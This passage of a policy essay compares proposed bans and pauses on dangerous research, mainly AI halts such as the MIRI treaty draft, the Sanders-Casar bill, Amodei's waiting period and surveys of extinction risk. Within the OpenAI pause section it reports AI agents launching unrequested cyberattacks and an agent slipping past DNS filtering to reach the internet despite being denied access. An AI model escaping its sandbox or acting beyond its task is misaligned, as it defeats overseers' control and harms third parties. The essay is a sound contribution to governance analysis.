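People could largely resolve the two fears in physics by calculation. For example, they could work out, without setting off a bomb, whether nuclear reactions in air would gain or lose energy. No comparable calculation is available for a mirror bacterium, because its behavior would depend on the immune systems of many species and on whole ecosystems.

The physicists also had more to lose from a halt. It would have left them without a bomb or with a collider they couldn't use, so they had reason to welcome a reassuring answer about the risk. Mirror bacteria offer little that researchers can't get in other ways. Adamala and colleagues mention making mirror molecules in bulk and treating patients with living mirror cells, but think both have alternatives.

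A narrow ban on making mirror bacteria can work because officials can describe such a bacterium in advance, and researchers can develop mirror drugs or study ordinary synthetic cells without making one. The useful research is harder to separate from the danger in bird flu experiments, because researchers learned which mutations mattered by creating the dangerous virus. People still disagree about whether dangerous AI work can be separated from the rest.

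Being able to separate dangerous research from useful research isn't enough if the permitted research makes the dangerous work much easier. Mirror life is estimated to be ten to 30 years away, so someone who broke the ban today would need a great deal of money and many years of difficult work, which others might notice. If drug research reduced that to a few months of routine work, the ban would have to stop every violator. To prevent this, Adamala and colleagues recommend that anyone trying to build a mirror bacterium should always face several difficult, expensive and slow steps. They also recommend regular reviews as science opens up new routes.

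The possibility of extinction affects how far permitted research should stay from the forbidden organism. If a danger is confined to one laboratory, banning only the last step might be enough. For mirror life, banning work on the mirror genome and the full set of mirror proteins as well makes sense, and perhaps the mirror ribosome too. Stopping all research on mirror molecules would remove little additional risk today, because nobody can yet turn them into a cell, but that could change if the remaining steps became easy.

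## Proposed halts to advanced AI compared

Nobody can say exactly what a dangerous AI system is before someone has built it, so people who want to halt AI propose banning something else, such as training runs above a certain size, research into better methods, or any system as capable as a person. Mirror bacteria are easier to ban because biologists can say exactly what governments should forbid. Each of the proposed AI bans would also cover harmless work, and the proposals differ in how much of that work they would give up.

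### From a six-month pause to an open-ended ban

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists signed it, including Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They worried about propaganda, lost jobs and losing control of civilisation. If companies would not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to "step in and institute a moratorium", a passage that the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders (2026) later quoted in a draft bill. They wanted developers to spend the six months writing shared safety rules for outside experts to audit, but no major company paused.

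Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), did not sign because he thought the letter's proposal did not go far enough. In *Time* the same month, he predicted that if anyone built superhuman AI under anything like current conditions, everyone on Earth would die. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. Countries would set a ceiling on the computing power anyone could use and lower it as methods improved. They would also have to be willing to bomb data centres used to break the rules. He considered an exception only for systems trained purely on biology problems, and he would have dropped it if it complicated matters.

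The Statement on Superintelligence, which tens of thousands of people signed in late 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. It sets no fixed duration or computing limit. The public could keep the ban in force because it disliked the technology, even if every scientist thought it safe. The statement does not specify who would decide whether scientists agreed.

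Others have tried to turn such demands into law. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is a draft treaty for a global moratorium on dangerous AI development, based partly on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. At MIRI, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote a much more detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It measures the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. In September 2026 Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar published a two-page plan for a bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The same month, Amodei argued for slowing AI down without stopping it, and OpenAI briefly stopped training its newest models.

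| Proposal or halt | What it stops | How long | Exit condition | Risk cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month letter, 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | None stated, though developers were to write safety rules | Propaganda, lost jobs, loss of control |
| Yudkowsky, 2023 | All large training runs | Indefinitely | None stated | The death of everyone on Earth |
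| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Until the condition is met | Scientific consensus on safety, and public support | A range of harms, up to extinction |
| MIRI treaty draft, 2025 | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and research towards superintelligence | Potentially decades | Proven alignment methods, controls on misuse and a monitored global project | Extinction |
| Sanders and Casar's ban, 2026 | Developing or deploying superintelligence | Permanently | None | Loss of control, overthrow of governments, biological weapons |
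| Sanders and Casar's pause, 2026 | Advanced AI development | Until the condition is met | A new federal agency with rules and a review process | The same |
| Amodei's waiting period, 2026 | Using a new model to improve later ones | 60 to 90 days for each model | The period ends, unless an agency extends it | AI that improves itself faster than people can control it |
| OpenAI's pause, 2026 | Training and evaluating its newest models | 11 days | OpenAI's own confidence in new safeguards | AI agents escaping their restrictions |

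At the extremes, people who predict worse outcomes propose stricter measures, but this pattern doesn't hold in between. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable and would justify halting for decades. They also quote Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 per cent chance of a catastrophe for civilisation, yet Amodei wants developers to continue at a slower pace. He thinks building AI carefully can make the risk very small, while the MIRI group thinks nobody knows how to do that.

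### The treaty draft

Much like Crawford, Scher and colleagues write that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that bans are not usually the best way to handle a dangerous technology. They make an exception for superintelligence because its worst outcome is irreversible. They think humanity could probably survive mass unemployment, AI-designed weapons or AI-assisted dictatorship, but not a superintelligence with the wrong goals.

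The draft would ban training any new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about four times the upper limit to train its R1 model, so it could not legally train R1 again. People could keep using existing models, but could add no more than 10²³ FLOP of further training to them. The drafters chose cautious limits because nobody knows how large a run has to be before it produces something dangerous.

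To enforce these limits, governments would have to find the world's existing AI chips, track new ones and check what people did with them. Anyone who owned chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia model, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at full speed, a legal, unmonitored cluster of that size would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴.

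The draft also forbids research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the treaty harder to verify. Research can't be counted as chips can, so governments would rely on intelligence gathering, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. Scher and colleagues think this monitoring is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would also check that approved training runs used only methods on an official list, since a new method would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research.

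An executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, would run the treaty, and either country could veto a decision. The council's chief official could tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it. The veto would protect against one country loosening the treaty for its own benefit, but it would also let either country block a stricter limit when better methods made the old one too loose.

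The drafters suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have spent years successfully solving problems, experts agree that their methods work, and governments have set up strong controls on misuse and a closely monitored global project. They concede that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially, but prefer to prepare for a much longer one because experts disagree about how hard alignment is, and governments could later decide that a shorter halt was enough.

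This is the most practical form of the argument that a larger harm justifies a longer halt. But the drafters also let governments add conditions about unemployment, concentration of power and geopolitical stability. The drafters themselves say people would probably survive those problems. A halt that continued until governments had solved them could last for decades after the danger of extinction had passed.

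### Whether the Sanders and Casar ban is narrow

The bill's temporary halt would end once a new cabinet-level agency was running and had rules for developing AI safely. As with the 2014 pause on funding for dangerous virus research, officials could meet this condition by writing a procedure, even if no one had learned how to remove the danger. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

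How narrow the permanent half is depends on the bill's definition of superintelligence. Sanders and Casar count a system as superintelligent if it can "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to do so. They also count any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

Under the bill's definition, an AI only has to "match" human ability, and only across "a broad range" of tasks, which is much less than every task. Axios reported that when Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI had just released its Astra model, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI about as capable as people. Amodei wrote in November that AI was surpassing human abilities "in domain after domain". A court could reasonably find that models already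 on sale met the definition. Because the new agency would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, companies might have to delete products that millions of people were using.

Sanders and Casar probably don't intend this. If the permanent ban already covered today's best models, the temporary pause would add little, and developers could not resume when it ended. The sponsors have also described the ban differently. In a press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders's office referred to systems that "surpass human intelligence" and also to systems that can evade shutdown commands. The Fortune article, published when the two lawmakers unveiled the bill on 23 September, likewise refers to a system that exceeds human ability. The choice between "match" and "exceed" could determine whether the law bans existing systems or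 only future ones.

Even with "exceed", the ban would deter work that its definition doesn't cover. Developers can't be sure how capable a model will be until they have trained it, and they would risk up to 20 years in prison and the forced closure of their company. They would therefore stop well below the prohibited level of capability. Specialised systems would fall outside the ban, because a program that outperforms every chemist at one task does not match people across a broad range of tasks. But developers of general models would have to guess how much improvement the law allowed.

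The permanent ban, as Sanders and Casar have worded it, is broad and breaks Crawford's rule. They could make it much narrower by keeping only the part about disempowering humanity. The MIRI draft takes roughly that approach, defining superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction. Nobody can safely test whether a system meets that definition by letting it try, so Scher and colleagues treat any unauthorised training above their limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Their definition is narrow, but the ban is still broad because it also covers work leading up to superintelligence.

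The press release also includes a warning about AI-designed biological weapons that might kill tens of millions of people. Removing the dangerous abilities or restricting access to them could prevent this, and the new agency would do that anyway. Only the fear of permanently losing control of AI explains why the ban on superintelligence has no exit condition.

The bill has little chance of passing a Republican-controlled Congress, as Fortune notes, and it would apply only in the United States. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Sanders and Casar would therefore also direct the government to seek international agreements. Without such agreements, a permanent American ban might delay superintelligence by less than a year.

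### Amodei's case for slowing down without stopping

Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in sophisticated ways, so developers could not have learned much from them about the risks of more advanced AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) compared this to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and he believes one or two extra years of studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

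Two developments changed Amodei's mind. AI had begun to advance much faster from about the summer of 2026 because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, including one on the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would fall far short of extinction, but he expected the possible damage to keep growing as models improved.

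He proposed that each leading company give independent evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that those countries' governments try to coordinate with China. Developers would keep training models throughout. The plan resembles an earlier request by more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies. In an open letter, they asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development, according to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*.

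*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei argues that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and that the benefits are enormous, and he believes that people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The essay also proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a way to control the pace of the most advanced development.

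The speed limit would bar a company from using a significantly more capable new model to improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days after developing it. A government agency could make this waiting period much longer. Anthropic is already trying a 14-day version on its own. Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that the company is also delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

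On 6 December Amodei went further, writing that if a pause were truly global and verifiable and included China, "then yes, we should do it". The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026) also quotes him as saying that the chance of this is very low, especially for an extended pause, "but we should try". He still opposed an American pause that China did not join. According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026), he considered a global slowdown more realistic, in which democracies would use security measures and export controls to hold China back, and China would limit its own development because AI could threaten the Communist Party.

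These statements are consistent if the pause Amodei called undesirable in November was mainly one that rivals could ignore. A verified global pause would remove the danger that an authoritarian state builds advanced AI first, though people would still have to wait for the benefits. On this reading, he and the MIRI group disagree more about whether other countries would keep to a halt than about whether the danger is serious enough for one. They also disagree about length, because he hopes to gain a year or two and the MIRI group is preparing for decades.

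China's foreign ministry replied on 8 December that it wanted "genuine multilateralism" and global rules to keep AI under control, The News International reported. The ministry did not endorse a pause. President Trump had said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

American competition law forbids some agreements between rivals to restrict what they produce, and Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that it might prevent AI companies from coordinating a halt. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination would need government support.

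### Replies from people who want a halt

Lifland welcomed the waiting period but thought the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible. A pause would provide more time and show China that the United States was serious, and the two governments could then negotiate a lasting slowdown. The MIRI treaty is one of the deals he would accept. If China refused and seemed determined to build superintelligence regardless, he would have the United States resume development, but only as fast as it needed to avoid falling behind.

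Lifland's plan starts with a short halt, meant mainly to make a longer one possible. He expects an American pause to give China a reason to negotiate, whereas Amodei expects it to give China an opportunity. China's reply to Amodei does not show which of them is right, because Amodei had offered a pause only if China joined.

The AI Futures Project also estimated how much time the waiting periods would gain. Its model tracks two milestones, when AI can fully automate AI research and when it can do nearly all white-collar work.

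| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automating nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are the middle values of wide ranges, and they assume that companies apply the waiting period throughout the rapid progress. For the longer waiting period, the model also generously assumes a start in January 2027 and a wait after every small improvement. Even so, the delay is well short of the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain and the many years that Lifland thinks necessary.

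Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was much harsher. He had earlier compared Amodei to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes slowing to 50. After seeing the 14-day offer, he thought 85 was a fairer figure than 50, and he wanted the driver to stop. If six more generations of models remain before the point of no return, which he considers optimistic, six 14-day waits add up to 84 days.

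The car comparison supports a halt only if stopping would keep the passengers safe. Amodei could reply that there are several cars and the others would drive on. Häggström answers on moral grounds that someone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to avoid or delay it, whatever competitors do. He supports a policy its advocates call "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA).

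If one company stops while others of similar ability carry on, the direct delay is small. Most of the benefit would have to come from the second half of the slogan, in which a leading company shocks governments into acting by shutting down its research. That might happen, but we can't judge how likely it is from the level of risk, so two people could agree that AI has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone and still disagree about whether Anthropic should stop alone.

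### OpenAI's pause and other companies' promises

On 25 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused training of its latest models. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again as new problems appeared (Condon 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). This was OpenAI's second halt in three months. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) gives the dates of the pause as 20 September to 1 October.

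北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in a Beijing business newspaper, reports that an AI agent that was supposed to have no internet access contacted a public chatbot. It did so through a gap it found in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and staff received it three minutes later. They blocked the route in two places and abandoned the training run. The company planned to start a new run with more measures to keep the model to its task.

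The pause covered training, evaluation and any use of the newest models with outside tools, but not ChatGPT or the services OpenAI sells to other developers. It was narrow and temporary, as Crawford would want. It shows that a leading company can halt its most valuable work at short notice, at least when a specific fault needs fixing.

OpenAI's eleven-day halt is a poor model for a halt over existential risk. OpenAI set the condition for resuming, judged for itself when it had met that condition, and competed throughout with companies that had not stopped. Eleven days is long enough to close a gap in a filter, but not to find out why models look for such gaps. A few weeks earlier, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had made a similar complaint about other temporary slowdowns, telling Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not "ad hoc decisions to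 slow down".

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped this promise in a later version of its safety policy, arguing that some promises make sense only if competitors match them, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were pausing too, according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*.

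When each company promises to stop only if the others do, they can all end up waiting for someone else to stop first. Such a promise suggests that they would accept a halt a government imposed on all of them. But it also means that the size of the danger alone has not been enough to make any of them stop for long.

### Whether chips and methods accumulate during a halt

A halt could lead to a compute overhang, a jump in AI ability when developers can use their saved-up chips again. New methods could build up in the same way if the halt stops only large training runs, because researchers would keep having ideas. Opponents conclude that a pause gains little time and then makes development more dangerous.

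A pause sometimes gains little time. In the AI Futures Project's model, Anthropic's six-week delay to its main training run puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Research continues during those six weeks, so the company recovers more than nine-tenths of the lost time. The 14-day waiting period does much better because the company can't use the newest AI researchers during it, and their lost work is harder to make up than a late start to a training run.

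Over several years, better methods could make a limit on training completely ineffective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after a little over four years a developer could match a run of 10²⁴ FLOP with one of 10²² FLOP, the size below which their treaty requires neither approval nor monitoring. After ten years, the developer would need almost 60,000 times less computing than at the start. Progress can also be sudden. The transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, was by itself worth about two years of ordinary progress.

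California's legislature is considering a bill with a similar weakness. SB 27 would limit the share of computing power that the largest developers could use for AI research, and would impose a waiting period like Amodei's. Both rules would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) support the bill but expect companies to get around it by doing their research with new models trained just below that threshold. Methods probably improve so fast that these models would outperform the larger, older ones to which the waiting period was meant to restrict companies.

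Even a halt that loses most of its delay backfires only if it leaves people worse off than no halt would have. The usual reason given for expecting this is that AI ability would jump when the halt ended. Suppose governments stop large training runs for two years, while methods improve threefold each year and the chips available to each developer double each year. The first run after the halt could then be equivalent to one 36 times larger than the last run before it. AI systems would pass in one step through several levels of ability that they would otherwise have reached one at a time, and developers would lose the chance to notice problems at each level.

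This is a real danger, but governments could reduce it by raising the limit gradually. The jump is also smaller if the halt covers more. If research stops as well, the two-year figure falls from 36 to four. If chip production also stops, there is hardly any jump. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a halt to hardware in March 2026. Their bill would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed a law that "expressly terminates the moratorium", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*.

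The MIRI draft stops research but lets existing chips stay in use under supervision. This makes enforcement harder, because a country that decided to break the treaty would already have the machines it needed and might build superintelligence before anyone could intervene. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, such a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They accepted the greater risk so that people could keep using the AI they already have.

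Safety knowledge also accumulates, so a pause helps only if researchers learn to control more capable systems faster than others learn to build them. A halt on all AI research stops both kinds of research, while a halt only on training lets both continue.

For AI, this weakens Crawford's idea that a ban need only be narrow or temporary. A pause that is both narrow and temporary may gain only a few days. To gain years, a pause has to cover research into better methods, and perhaps chips. People who want a useful temporary halt therefore have a reason to make it broad, even if they think the risk of extinction is fairly small.

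### Whether dangerous AI research can be separated from the rest

A broad halt gives up fewer benefits if governments can exempt harmless work. The easiest line to draw is between general and specialised models. Customers can usually tell whether a product does one job or many, and most specialised systems need far less computing power. The MIRI draft allows specialised systems such as self-driving cars, Yudkowsky considered an exception for biology, and Hendrycks would exempt programs that predict protein structures.

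It is harder to separate the research behind specialised systems from the research behind general ones. Google researchers introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), a paper about machine translation, which is a useful, specialised application that a ban would exempt. Their largest model took about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, less than 1/400 of the level at which the MIRI treaty would begin monitoring. Neither a ban that exempted specialised work nor a limit on computing would have stopped the most important advance towards today's general models.

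Scher and colleagues would try to stop such advances by restricting the methods themselves. They define the methods behind frontier models to include network design, training algorithms, data preparation and ways of spreading work across many chips. Much of a university machine learning department works on these subjects. They say they want restrictions "as narrow as possible" and hope for almost no effect outside AI. But they admit that the restrictions might have to be "somewhat broad within AI", and might have to be extended if someone found a promising approach that needed few chips.

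Amodei's waiting period would restrict how a company uses its new model. The company could sell the model to customers and use it for safety work, but not to build the next model. Amodei points out that companies already use AI for many routine parts of development, such as writing code to filter data, and that there is a gradual progression from these tasks to a model designing its own successor. Anyone checking compliance would have to know the purpose of each task as well as what the model did, which is one reason he wants independent evaluators inside companies.

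Companies could also easily move work across the line. Lifland and colleagues note that under SB 27 a startup could immediately use a large developer's newest model for AI research, and the results might get back to the developer. Independent checks of how companies divide their computing power would start only in October 2028, 18 months after the limits took effect. Until then, the regulator could not audit the companies.

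Safety research may be the hardest to separate from research that advances AI capabilities. A method that makes a model follow its user's intentions more reliably also makes it more useful, and a more useful model brings in more revenue, which can buy more chips. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give answers they rate higher, began partly as alignment research. It then helped make ChatGPT a successful product.

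A halt can still allow a good deal of safety work. Under the MIRI draft, researchers could study existing models and train them further to a limited extent. If Amodei is right that current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight", this could keep researchers busy for years. But, as with his remark about bacteria, what they learn from today's models may not hold for much more capable ones, and they would eventually have to build a slightly better model to find out. Scher and colleagues oppose waiting until the last safe moment to pause, because nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear.

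Dangerous work can therefore be separated from harmless work reasonably well in finished products, but poorly in the research behind general models. Someone who fears only misuse of a particular ability, such as designing viruses, can ask for a narrow ban on releasing models that have it. There is no equally precise target for a ban meant to prevent an uncontrollable superintelligence, so such a ban would either have large gaps or stop a lot of harmless work.

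### The case for a lasting ban

In "AI Survival Stories", the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne describe four ways humanity might survive the development of AI. Scientific barriers might prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful. Humanity might ban the research that would make it extremely powerful. Extremely powerful systems might have goals that don't lead them to destroy humanity. Or people might be able to detect and disable systems whose goals would lead them to do so. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. Sterri and Skjelbred focus on the second, examining strategies for a long-lasting ban.

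The value of such a ban depends on how likely the other three are to fail. If, to use invented numbers, each has an independent 30 per cent chance of saving humanity, there is a 34 per cent chance that all three fail. A ban with an even chance of holding would cut the risk of extinction to 17 per cent. If each of the other three had a 90 per cent chance of success, the same ban would cut the risk from 0.1 per cent to 0.05 per cent. The harm is human extinction in both cases, but the ban is much more valuable in the first because the alternatives are more likely to fail.

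A lasting ban also has to hold every year. If it had a 2 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it would have an even chance of lasting 34 years and about a 13 per cent chance of lasting a century. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty could fail if a member runs a secret project or a country outside it builds superintelligence. Governments might then have to choose between tolerating that danger and abandoning the treaty to build superintelligence themselves.

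The chance of collapse favours a conditional ban over a permanent one. If scientists needed 30 years to learn how to build superintelligence safely, a conditional ban with those odds would have a better than even chance of lasting until they finished. A permanent ban could still collapse after that, and waiting longer would bring no further benefit. Supporters of a permanent ban would need safety research as much as anyone, because without it people would face the original danger if the ban collapsed, and chips would probably be better by then.

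## Estimates of the risk and public support for a halt

Governments need to estimate the risk from AI before they can match a research ban to it. In the best-known survey of AI researchers, half put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 5 per cent or more, but answers ranged from zero to 100 per cent. Polls show that most Americans want AI to develop more slowly, but they give much less evidence about whether people want a temporary pause, a conditional ban or a permanent one.

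### What researchers and forecasters estimate

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers several times since 2016. In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading conferences and journals, offered to pay them, and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of about 15 per cent. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, one question was what probability respondents put on "future AI advances causing human extinction" or an equally permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The 1,321 people who received this version of the question gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90 per cent of answers ranged from zero to 70 per cent.

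The median estimates of the risk hardly changed even as researchers came to expect powerful AI sooner. The medians were 5 per cent in 2016, and 5 or 10 per cent in 2022 and 2023, depending on the question. Between 2022 and 2023, researchers brought forward by 13 years the date by which they gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 but had not published the results when it wrote its FAQ, so the published answers predate the AI agents that now do much of the work in AI laboratories.

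A more recent survey asked about a smaller disaster. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10 per cent of the world's population within five years. It described two scenarios for 2030. In one, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, and in the other it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives these medians:

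| Catastrophe happens by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These figures are of little use for estimating the risk of extinction, since a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would leave more than seven billion survivors. But they suggest that the danger depends heavily on the pace of progress. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that this is because fast progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt.

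Some people who work on AI safety give much higher numbers. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, wrote in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026) that there is "about a 50% chance we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Marcus Williams of OpenAI put it at 70 per cent within three years if governments did not regulate AI and developers did not agree to slow down, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind told reporters that the chance was at least 10 per cent, which he called "ridiculously high" (*AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, The Jerusalem Post).

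These numbers are not directly comparable, because Hubinger and Williams chose different periods and Williams assumed that nobody would intervene. An estimate like Williams's is the most useful kind for deciding on a ban, because it shows the risk without one. A forecaster may give a low number because they expect governments to stop dangerous AI in time. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected smaller disasters to prompt new protections before AI could kill a tenth of humanity, so their low estimates would be a poor argument against those protections.

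### Why people dispute the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. A forecaster could justify a probability with the frequency of similar past events, as insurers do for car crashes, or with a well-tested theory, as astronomers do for asteroid impacts. Narayanan and Kapoor think that neither is available for AI, which has never caused human extinction, so forecasters have only personal judgement. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes them as saying that forecasters have no special knowledge that makes "their hunches more credible than yours or ours". Shendruk adds that an average of baseless estimates is also baseless.

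In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for a tournament on threats to humanity. The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster, someone with a proven record of accurate predictions, gave 0.38 per cent. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions were known, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had done about equally well on them overall. These results give no reason to prefer either group's estimate of extinction. Even if one group had done better, skill at predicting the next three years may not extend to an unprecedented event decades away.

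#### Wording

Small changes to a question can change the answer a great deal. AI Impacts gave some researchers a narrower version of its question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI. A disaster with that cause cannot be more likely than an AI disaster of any kind, yet the median answer was 10 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for the broader question. AI Impacts assigned the versions at random to different people, so no individual was being inconsistent, but the difference shows that many respondents did not have a settled number in mind.

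Forecasts of AI progress have a similar problem. In 2023, researchers gave an even chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but they didn't give the same chance for every *occupation* until 2116.

The most extreme example comes from a study of how people express small probabilities. Participants read examples of rare events, such as a one-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, before giving their answers in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than answers given as percentages. A drop that large would turn 5 per cent into roughly one in 20 million, which might be too low to justify any ban, even if 5 per cent seemed to justify a broad one. AI Impacts replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that nobody knows whether the lower answers are more accurate. It also doubts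 that AI researchers who wrote 5 per cent meant a minuscule risk, since they could easily have written zero or 1 per cent.

AI Impacts concedes that its question leaves unclear which disaster people have in mind. Someone who answered 5 per cent might think that extinction is very unlikely but that permanent disempowerment is not. Both are existential risks, but people who survived a supposedly permanent loss of power could in principle still resist or recover from it.

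#### Selection

The people who answer a survey may differ from those who don't. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the AI Impacts survey after reading its questions. He told Scientific American that he thought many of them were written from the viewpoint of people who already feared an AI catastrophe (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*). If many sceptics also declined, the survey would exaggerate researchers' fears. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a possible bias in the other direction, because people who build AI for a living may be unusually optimistic about it.

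AI Impacts tried to limit the first problem by saying in its invitation only that the survey was about the future of AI progress. The median was also 5 per cent among respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so a few committed safety campaigners cannot have produced the result. The survey still can't show what the 85 per cent of invited researchers who didn't respond would have said.

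Groups that gather to discuss the danger give far higher answers, so a politician could cite informed people in support of very different estimates. Fifty-nine specialists in existential risk, surveyed before a meeting in 2026, gave a median of 25 per cent for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. The audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave a median between 40 and 60 per cent in answer to a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026)).

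Researchers at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), with a response rate that AI Impacts puts at 4 per cent. They asked "What worries you most about AI?" rather than asking for probabilities. Existential threats did not dominate the replies, according to the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* This is compatible with the AI Impacts result. A researcher can believe that AI has a 5 per cent chance of ending humanity and still mention misinformation first, because it is already happening.

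Agreement among AI systems is not independent evidence about the risk, because they learned from what people have written, including published surveys. When Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models, the median answer was 10 per cent, and their answers varied far less than researchers' do.

### Deciding without a reliable number

AI Impacts accepts that its forecasts are rough, but argues that policymakers have to guess anyway. A government that lets companies continue is acting as if the risk is low enough, or the benefits great enough, to justify it.

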